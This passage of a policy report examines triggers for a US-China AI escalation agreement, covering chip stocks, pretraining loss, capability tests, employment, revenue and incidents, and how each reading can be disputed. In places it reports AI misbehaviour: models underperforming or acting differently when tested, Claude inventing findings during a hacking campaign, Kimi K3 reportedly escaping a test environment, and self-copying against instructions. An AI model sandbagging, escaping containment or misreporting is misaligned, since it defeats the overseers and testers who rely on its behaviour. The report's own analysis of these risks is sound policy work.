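Suppose a training run takes 100 days, the model is dangerous as soon as it is finished, and the trigger fires on the first day of the run. The rival needs 30 days to observe the run, and the two governments then need 60 days to certify the reading and 30 to decide. That makes 120 days, so the stricter rules begin 20 days after the model is finished. If a chip-stock trigger had fired a year before the run began, the lead time would have been 465 days, and the governments would have had 345 days to spare.

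With the same delays, other triggers would give these results:

| When the trigger fires | Lead time | Useful warning |
|---|---|---|
| The chip stock crosses its threshold a year before the run | 465 days | 345 days |
| The developer announces the run 90 days in advance | 190 days | 70 days |
| The run begins | 100 days | −20 days |
| The run reaches half its planned compute | 50 days | −70 days |
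| A test of the finished model finds the danger | 0 days | −120 days |

A trigger on training compute would normally fire partway through a run, when the compute used passes the threshold, unless developers had to announce their plans. If the model became dangerous only on release, 60 days after training, every figure in the table would rise by 60, and a trigger at the start of the run would leave 40 days.

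The governments could remove the 30 days for deciding by agreeing in advance that the obligation starts as soon as they certify the reading. A trigger at the start of the run would then give 10 days of warning instead of taking effect 20 days late. A trigger based on chip stocks would still give 175 days of warning even if smuggling made the chips so hard to count that observing took 200 days.

Each day of delay matters more when AI progress is faster. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising about 14 points a year, so it rises about five points during 120 days of procedure. At twice that pace, it would rise about nine.

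### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

The 345 days of warning are useful only if the size of a chip stock still indicates how capable the resulting models will be. OpenAI provided some new evidence on 22 November 2026, when it published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes that developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

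Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

pretraining loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

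Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. A model that always gives the correct token a 40% chance has a loss of 0.92, and one that always gives it 47% has a loss of 0.76. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics once loss fell below 0.8, and at about 0.76 they began solving math problems that had been open for years. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 that nobody yet knows how to test for.

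Loss can give earlier warning than a test of the finished model because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

METR used OpenAI's record to calculate how quickly loss had been falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*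 (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article that an editor reviews.

Such a speed-up would remove most of the warning time from a trigger based on loss. Suppose the trigger is a loss of 0.76 and the danger begins at 0.70. A developer would take 2.7 years to get from one to the other at the old rate, but only about 140 days at the new rate. Procedure would take 120 of those days, leaving about 20 before the danger begins.

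It is harder to tell whether capability has been growing faster than inputs, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates rather than against training compute, as Raschka would like. Steady growth in compute normally brings smaller and smaller reductions in loss, so something else must have changed, such as the training methods or how fast OpenAI added compute.

gw suggests a fairly mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved the problems, applied two years of accumulated human research, and trained on computing power it had not been using fully. gw does not claim to know that this happened but thinks METR should have treated it as the hypothesis to beat. If it did, OpenAI's chip stock grew well before its models improved. A chip-stock trigger could have given early warning of the jump, but nobody could have used it to predict the date.

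The speed-up may also be partly due to how OpenAI measured loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this. OpenAI admits that its test dataset is small, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve, but accepts that it could.

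Even an accurate record of loss would miss much of the progress developers have made. Mowshowitz notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about 19 months of progress. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which does not affect pretraining loss. Most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 would therefore not have set off a trigger based on loss.

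Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so a rival state can compare how each company's loss has changed but can't tell which company's models have the lower loss.

### The same ability from less compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 revision of an earlier post, compares three estimates of its speed:

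- Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months.
- Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which means a halving every 6 months.
- Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold improvement a year, or a halving about every 7½ months.

DeepSeek-V3 fits this range. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and beat it with a seventh of the compute, which works out to the required compute halving every seven and a half months.

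At these rates, a fixed compute trigger soon becomes outdated. A capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP two years from now. A trigger at 10^27 would then miss a model that reached the same level with an eighth of the compute. Training that model in the same time would also take only an eighth as many chips, so a trigger based on chip stocks needs regular revision too.

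Developers' compute grows while their methods improve. If they use four times as much compute each year and get three times as much from each operation, the combined gain is twelvefold, or about 3.6 doublings a year. Someone counting only operations would see two of those doublings.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress. They trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44 in six years, or by half every 13 months.

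Model size may explain part of the difference. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, a new design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Patel and Han only tested runs up to 10^19 FLOP, but they expect better data to matter less for large models, so nobody can simply scale up their figure.

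Patel and Han's main result is awkward for foreign observers because satellites can detect a new data centre but can't show whether a company has improved how it filters training data. They cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that automated researchers could test many such improvements by experiment. Automating AI R&D might therefore speed up the progress that is hardest to see from outside.

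### More computing after training

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem. They can do this as soon as training ends, without ordering chips or starting another run, so a rival watching for either would get no warning.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which give longer answers.

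That timing does not prove that longer answers caused the speed-up, because developers also used more reinforcement learning over the same few months. Epoch AI found no speed-up on one of its four measures, which is based on WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch thinks developers may not have aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, the size of a speed-up depends partly on how many attempts and tools a test allows, and negotiators would have to agree on these conditions before choosing a trigger.

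According to Techkoll, neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers say longer answers may partly explain this. They suggest that models may also differ in how well they use the extra output, so scores on capability tests could rise while loss hardly changes.

If progress depended mainly on spending more to run each model, it would slow down once the cost became too high. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most recent progress probably didn't come from such spending. A comment on the post suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizon does. If so, higher spending may explain much of the gain.

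When a model gains ability by using more computation per problem, a developer's stock of chips is a more useful indicator than training compute, because it limits how widely the developer can use that ability. If a model uses ten times as many operations per problem, the same chips can handle only a tenth as many problems.

When a new training method speeds up one company's progress, it can give early warning of similar speed-ups at companies that adopt the method later. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, since updated) that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that the second speed-up may be a later effect of the same reasoning training, while METR tentatively attributes most of it to AI helping with research. If nostalgebraist is right, anyone who noticed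 OpenAI's speed-up had about a year's notice that a competitor might have a similar one.

### Jumps ahead of the trend

Negotiators could allow for gradual progress by projecting trends and setting triggers early, but this would fail if a model arrived well ahead of the trend. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

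Governments that had relied on the trend to give them seven months, or about 210 days, would have planned on 120 days for their procedures and 90 to spare, only to find that a model already had the ability. One model does not establish a faster trend, since a jump may come from an unusually large training run that brings forward later gains. But a treaty has to cover single models too, because one could cause serious harm.

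AI R&D automation could produce much larger surprises. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the findings of a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Participants disagreed about how likely an extreme acceleration in AI progress was, but broadly agreed that it was possible. The report concludes that such an acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

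Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science about processes that have several steps. If AI systems do some share of research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share automated)

Automating half the work doubles the pace of research, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes at the end. Someone who expects automation to stop at 50% and someone who expects it to reach 99% would predict the same results until automation reaches 50%, so early data can't show which of them is right.

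Workshop participants could also explain away evidence against their views. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could see a lasting weakness, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software that developers would soon fix. When AI systems took over more research tasks, sceptics could say that those were the easy ones.

Toner and colleagues therefore suggest watching how fast models move up a ladder of research skills, from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas and finally setting strategy. If models took 18 months to master the first step and 9 to master the second, the shorter gap would be some evidence of acceleration. But data on the highest skills may appear only shortly before full automation. Companies may also keep their best models internal for longer as these become more valuable for research, which would make tests of released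 models lag further behind.

A dangerous acceleration inside a company might not affect the outside world immediately. AI systems that are good at AI research may still need new data, or slow trial and error, before they can do much in biology or manufacturing. Toner and colleagues note that this lag could give governments time to respond. Other workshop participants thought that AI capable of automating AI research would obviously succeed at many other tasks too. If they are right, a late signal would leave governments little time to respond.

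### How late employment figures move

Call centres are one of the clearest places to look for an economic effect of AI, because chatbots can do some of the same work. Global call-centre employment kept growing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and peaked in December 2023. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3% below that peak.

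The decline has averaged less than 2% a year. Nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, a trigger that required an occupation to lose a fifth of its jobs in two years would still be far from firing. Developers have released far more capable models in that time. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scores 127 on the capability index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174. A government that waited for employment data would be reacting to the effects of models that developers had replaced long before.

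The unemployment rate might miss some of AI's effects on workers. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who move on find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. These moves may hardly change the unemployment rate. Revelio Labs found that the decline in call-centre work began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which makes AI a plausible cause but doesn't prove it.

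Employment may be a slow indicator even inside AI companies. Toner and colleagues warn that companies could sideline their researchers before hiring and dismissals change. Figures on how staff divide their time would probably change sooner, but a rival state would need the companies' records to see them.

Among the five indicators, those that move earliest are the least specific. A rival can learn from a large chip order, up to two years ahead, that somebody will be able to train a powerful model, but not whether that model will have dangerous abilities, such as hacking power stations. A capability test can identify a dangerous ability, but often leaves less time than two governments need to act. An incident is the clearest proof, but it comes only after people have been harmed.

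## How each indicator can be disputed

A government that doesn't want stricter rules can delay them by prolonging a dispute over an indicator's reading, even if it never wins the dispute, because the rules don't start until both governments accept that the trigger has been met.

Suppose two countries agree to stop fishing in a shared sea once the yearly catch passes 100,000 tonnes. They may disagree about the measurement, because one thinks the boats landed 90,000 tonnes and the other thinks 110,000. They may agree on every landing but disagree about the counting rule, for example whether it includes dead fish that crews threw back. Or they may both accept a total of 110,000 tonnes but disagree about whether it means overfishing or a year when fish were unusually plentiful.

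Better instruments can settle a dispute over measurement, but negotiators have to decide whether to count discarded fish, preferably before anyone knows whom the decision will hurt. More data may narrow a dispute over what an indicator means, but a government that dislikes the conclusion can often find another explanation.

Daley similarly divides the problems of monitoring AI into detection, which means finding a secret cluster, and accounting, which means adding up the compute used in a training run spread over several companies or countries. More efficient training methods cause a different problem, because they change what a given amount of compute can produce.

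### Three disputes from the Cold War

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Analysts could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake using seismographs, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. He believed an American negotiator had already told the Soviets that about three would be enough, but the negotiator denied saying so.

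According to Daley, each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and every extra inspection was also another chance to spy. Neither number came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed on other matters, including how inspections would work, and the treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, on which Daley relies, treats "adequate" verification as a political choice of this kind. Scientists can work out how small a test would have to be for their instruments to miss it, and how often those instruments would raise a false alarm. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about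 geology, construction and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater and treated any remaining chance of successful cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters pointed out how hard the trick would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Better science could have narrowed the range of assumptions, but it could not have settled how much risk was too much.

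The 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 led to a dispute over measurement, because each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves, with a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log10(yield in kilotons)

The constants a and b depend on the rock. Seismologists have used values of about 3.92 and 0.81 for the American test site in Nevada, and about 4.45 and 0.75 for the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan. A 150-kiloton test would therefore register a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan, because the hotter rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the waves. An American who applied the Nevada formula to that Soviet test would estimate its yield at about 460 kilotons, three times the limit.

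From 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the tests were within the limit. The treaty's protocol required both sides to exchange the geological data and test yields needed to correct the formula, but only after ratification. American critics of the treaty cited the uncertain yields as a reason not to ratify it.

The two governments broke this circle with the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988. At each test site, visiting scientists ran a cable into the ground near the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave the yield without relying on distant seismographs. A new protocol then permitted such measurements at larger tests, which allowed both countries to ratify the treaty. More data settled the dispute, but it took 14 years and required both governments to let rival scientists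 onto their test sites.

The Vienna talks on forces in central Europe ran from 1973 to 1989. NATO and the Warsaw Pact came to accept a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops each, but they never agreed on how many were already there. In 1976 the Warsaw Pact declared about 805,000 of its own, and NATO estimated roughly 150,000 more. To meet the ceiling, the Pact would have had to withdraw about 105,000 soldiers by its own figure and about 255,000 by NATO's. Some of the gap may have come from counting rules, such as whether to include soldiers doing jobs that civilians did in Western armies.

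NATO stopped insisting on agreed starting figures in 1985, but the talks still ended without a treaty. The 1990 agreement that succeeded them mainly limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, which are easier to count than soldiers. AI is a harder case because it isn't a single weapon system that inspectors can easily count or verify, as Sun, a Chinese scholar, points out in a quote in Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*.

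### What counts as one training run

Two governments could have complete records of a company's chips and still disagree about how much compute it used to train a model. Developers train in stages, and they may also use other models to generate training data, continue training somebody else's model, or divide the work among several sites.

Existing laws count training computation differently. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act includes all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including that used to produce synthetic data (training material written by models). California's law counts the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining, 3 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^26 for synthetic data. The total is 1.1 × 10^27 under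 the European rule but 9 × 10^26 without the synthetic data, so a trigger at 10^27 would be reached only if synthetic data counts.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, makes the choice of rule much more important, because the stronger model's owner has already paid for most of the compute. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese labs and its Claude models, through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Suppose each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, and the American model performed 200 billion operations for each token. The answers would then have taken about 6 × 10^21 FLOP to produce. If a Chinese company used all of them in a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and the American model had taken 10^26 FLOP to train, three counting rules would give these totals:

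| What the rule counts | Total for the Chinese model |
|---|---|
| The Chinese company's own training | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| That training and the production of the American answers | 3.006 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Both of these and the training of the American model | 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP |

The highest compute total is 34 times the lowest, even though nobody disputes any of the measurements. The lowest total leaves out the stronger model, which is the source of much of the distilled model's ability. The highest overstates that ability, because distillation can't reproduce everything the stronger model can do. New York's legislators tried to avoid having to calculate a total. The version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from one above the law's threshold, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

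### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build their models. They also disputed DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million, writing that the figure left out the cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation.

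The dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is about which costs to count. The figure could be an accurate account of what DeepSeek spent on chips for its final training run but a poor guide to what the model's abilities cost to develop.

Beijing has both denied the accusations and defended distillation as a normal practice. In July, after earlier accusations against Moonshot, China's Ministry of Commerce wrote in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the charges lacked any actual evidence, and described distillation as common in the industry. It repeated both points the day after the September advisory. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies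 also distil Chinese models. A government can use both arguments at once, and if evidence disproves the denial, it can still dispute what the facts mean.

The charge of a double standard has some support. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) found prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. If a treaty counted the compute behind every model a product depends on, American totals would therefore include some Chinese compute.

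What distillation shows can also be disputed. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models. The American agencies were also cautious about the government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

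American and Chinese officials had already discussed the matter privately in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. The official said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Complete logs of the exchanges would show how much material the companies took, but working out how much it helped would require training the same models without it.

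### The opening chip count

The dispute most like the one in Vienna would be over how many chips each state holds when an agreement begins. If the trigger were two million H100-equivalents, China could leave out smuggled chips and declare about 1.2 million. With smuggled chips included, Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 million, so the United States could cite the upper end and insist that the stricter rules had already begun.

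Chinese officials may not know how many foreign chips are in the country, because smugglers and their customers have reasons to avoid government records. A declaration lower than an American estimate is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, although American opponents of the agreement would probably treat it as strong evidence.

The type of obligation determines whether a state is tempted to understate or overstate its chip stock. If stricter rules begin at a common ceiling, each side gains by declaring too few chips. But each side gains by declaring too many if the agreement freezes it at its opening stock, and it might count broken chips or orders that haven't arrived.

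The parties also have to decide how to count the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. A rule based on location would assign those chips to the countries where they are installed, and a rule based on ownership would assign them to the cloud companies' home countries. Only a rule based on use would add them to China's total, raising the estimated range from 1.5 to 2.8 million chips to roughly 2.5 to 3.8 million, all of which is above a two-million trigger.

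The US government has acted as if it matters who uses the chips, since its November restrictions covered chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But a rule based on who uses the chips is the hardest to check, because customers can change from one hour to the next.

Negotiators could avoid part of the argument by counting only chips added after the agreement takes effect, because factories and customs offices have records of those. The trigger would then respond to growth. But a state with a large secret stock would keep it, and the other side would have to accept that.

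### Test conditions and the people who run the tests

A capability score depends on how testers set up the test. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain program on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts is 64%. Both numbers are correct, but a government that wants a low score can argue that only the 5% figure is realistic.

A July 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by British and American government testers shows how many such choices there are. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the testers switched off system-level safeguards on the closed American models used for comparison, which are on in the public versions. They gave Kimi K3 only some of the tests because of how they had to host it. Their estimate of its overall ability was less certain because it relied on a single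 benchmark. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2. But in 41 tasks involving flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

Testing models without their safeguards is a reasonable way to learn what they can do, since a thief or a careless employee might run one that way, but it is less suited to comparing the dangers that members of the public face. States would have to agree on one purpose before specifying a test in a treaty.

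American countermeasures against distillation could make Chinese tests of American models unreliable. The three agencies suggested that AI companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A Chinese institute that sent thousands of benchmark questions to an American model would look much like a distiller. It might therefore get worse answers and underestimate the model, and Beijing could reasonably reject any score from such a test.

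A model may also perform below its real ability in a test, either because its developer trained it to or because it behaves differently when it detects a test. A high score on fresh tasks is fairly good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one. This matters because an escalation agreement depends heavily on low scores to show that stricter rules should not be triggered. Testers can repeat the test with more help and more effort. A higher score would prove that the first was too low, but another low score would not prove that they had found the model's limit.

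Who does the testing also matters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main evaluator of AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. In its July statement, China's commerce ministry described the interval between Chinese and American releases as extremely short and called some Chinese models world-leading. The ministry gave no measurements and was answering the accusations about distillation, not CAISI's report, but the two governments were publicly describing very different gaps.

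Beijing could argue that CAISI is not a neutral judge. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models and to assess the state of international competition. This doesn't make its tests wrong, and CAISI has also reported Chinese progress. For example, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release in November 2025. But because CAISI measures how far ahead the United States is, it would be an awkward choice to judge compliance with an agreement about slowing the United States down.

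Politics has also affected what CAISI publishes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head in April 2026, four days into the job, over his earlier work at Anthropic. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still appeared in July, but Congressman Khanna complained in an August letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI was no longer publishing results (Khanna, 2026).

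An executive order in June also set up a secret test of models' hacking ability. The results determine which models qualify for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release. Secrecy may be sensible within the United States, since a published threshold could reveal something about American cyber operations. But a secret test would not work between rivals, because Beijing can't accept a result from a test it has never seen.

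Asia Society finds that in both capitals, the people who know how to test models often lack authority and the officials with authority lack the expertise, so neither government has an evaluator that could speak for it. That may be a more immediate obstacle than mistrust, because two testing teams can't reconcile their results until both exist and have permission to talk. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* summarizes Bessent's plans for the dialogue, which include sharing testing methods. That could settle disputes over how testers ran a test, but the governments would still have to decide what score is too high.

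### Who or what caused an incident

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for a few important decisions. Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented them. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check the account.

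China denied involvement. It had responded similarly that summer, when the United States and its allies blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide campaign known as Salt Typhoon. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), a spokesman said that China opposes and fights hacking, and objected to disinformation spread for political purposes.

Anthropic had logs of what Claude did, but the logs alone could not prove who was giving the instructions. Investigators usually link an account to a government using evidence such as the choice of targets, shared infrastructure and secret intelligence. Publishing that intelligence could reveal how they got it, so a government can make a correct accusation and still be unable to prove it to the country it accuses.

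Even with perfect evidence, the two governments might disagree about whether the campaign should trigger stricter rules. It would have met a trigger that covered any serious attack carried out mainly by AI, but not one limited to AI systems that break into computers without human instructions, because people chose the targets. The governments would then have to decide whose incident it was, since the model was American, the alleged operators were Chinese and the victims were in several countries.

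Open models make responsibility harder to assign. Khanna's letter also says that Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment in August, after Moonshot had released it for anyone to download. If an American tester lets a Chinese model escape, Washington can blame the developer for building a model that would escape, and Beijing can blame the tester for not containing it.

Accusations can add to the number of recorded incidents. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which collects news reports, has an entry for the September advisory, called *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026). The entry's automated explanation is that the event involved AI systems and their use by Chinese companies. That criterion is reasonable for a public database meant to have broad coverage. But if an agreement's trigger were based on the number of incidents, the same criterion would let each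 government bring its rival closer to stricter rules by accusing it.

A Chinese expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. China already has a reason to suspect a deliberate attack. In March 2026 a journalist asked its foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of Chinese power grids. The spokeswoman answered, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), that the United States had long been "the leading source of instability in cyberspace". If an American model accidentally gained access to a Chinese grid, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether to believe an American message saying it was an accident.

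### OpenAI's revenue

Company revenue can be disputed because sales can be counted in different ways. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent sales scaled up to a full year, was $70 billion. In October, Axios reported that the real figure was about $20 billion lower. Sources said that somebody had adjusted the figure upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

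Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model, and the cloud company passes $20 on to OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue from the sale is $100 if it counts what the customer paid and $20 if it counts what it received. Under American accounting rules, the correct figure depends on whether the developer controls the service before the customer gets it, so two companies with different contracts can correctly report similar sales in different ways. The September figure, but not the October one, would have set off a trigger at $60 billion.

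This dispute is unusually easy to prevent, because the parties could require companies to report both figures and specify in the treaty which one counts. They could still disagree about what that figure means. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal, while the company described itself as "rapidly growing". Flat sales at one developer might mean that AI had become less useful, or only that customers had moved to a competitor. In either case, the parties would learn little about the danger of the models that OpenAI uses internally.

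### The "genuine security threat"

The broadest dispute over meaning concerns the Chinese state broadcaster's demand to separate a "genuine security threat" from mere competition. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the broadcaster, made the demand in a 30 August 2026 post attacking Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account often signals official thinking, and it insisted that all the parties draw the line jointly.

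In an escalation agreement, this means a trigger could fire correctly without obliging either state to act. Suppose a Chinese model scores above an agreed threshold for hacking ability. The United States could call it a threat to every power grid in the world. China could accept the score but reply that the model is simply a good product, and that the United States wants to restrict it because it competes with American ones.

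Beijing's suspicion has some basis. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Bessent discussed the guardrails and called it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead in the same interview. In September, China's commerce ministry made a related complaint, accusing Washington of tying the interests of certain companies to national security.

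China has done something similar. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) recalls that China's industry ministry publicly accused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, of containing a security backdoor that could send users' locations and identities to remote servers. Both the backdoor and the distillation campaigns might be real, but in each case a government raised security concerns about a product that competes with its own country's. Officials also have mixed motives. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials feared Anthropic's Mythos model could be used as a weapon against their country, and also questioned why Anthropic wouldn't let China use it for normal purposes.

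The post's other condition was that the United States first prove that the rules bind its own companies. Washington would have to investigate them, publish the purpose, scope and rules of the companies' own "identification mechanisms", and submit them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met this condition. The government has restricted American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, while exempting Chinese open models from its review system, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of leading models from January 2028. That assessment seems generous, because the Center names no measure that makes the companies publish their identification mechanisms. The administration had also kept its review system secret, which made it hard to prove that the system bound anyone.

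The Center proposes that the two governments define a genuine threat narrowly at first and expand the definition later. The Chinese side had itself mentioned joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of "capabilities that could genuinely cause serious harm". A short list might include a model that copies itself onto outside computers against instructions, or one that helps a novice make a pathogen. Either would endanger both countries, so neither government could easily dismiss it as mere competition. Hacking ability would be harder to include, because each government may want it for its own intelligence agencies.

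A shared threshold requires both states to agree, so either can block it. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warns that if governments treat every AI advance as one side's gain and the other's loss, cooperation on safety becomes hardest when they need it most. The best time to agree on a list of indicators is therefore before either side has a model that meets them. The presidents had not agreed on a list by their November summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance reports that, by Trump's account, they discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not discuss a specific definition.

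### Which disputes more data could settle

The table sorts the main disputes by whether more data could settle them. When the parties disagree over counting rules, data can show how much the choice of rule matters, but the parties still have to agree on one.

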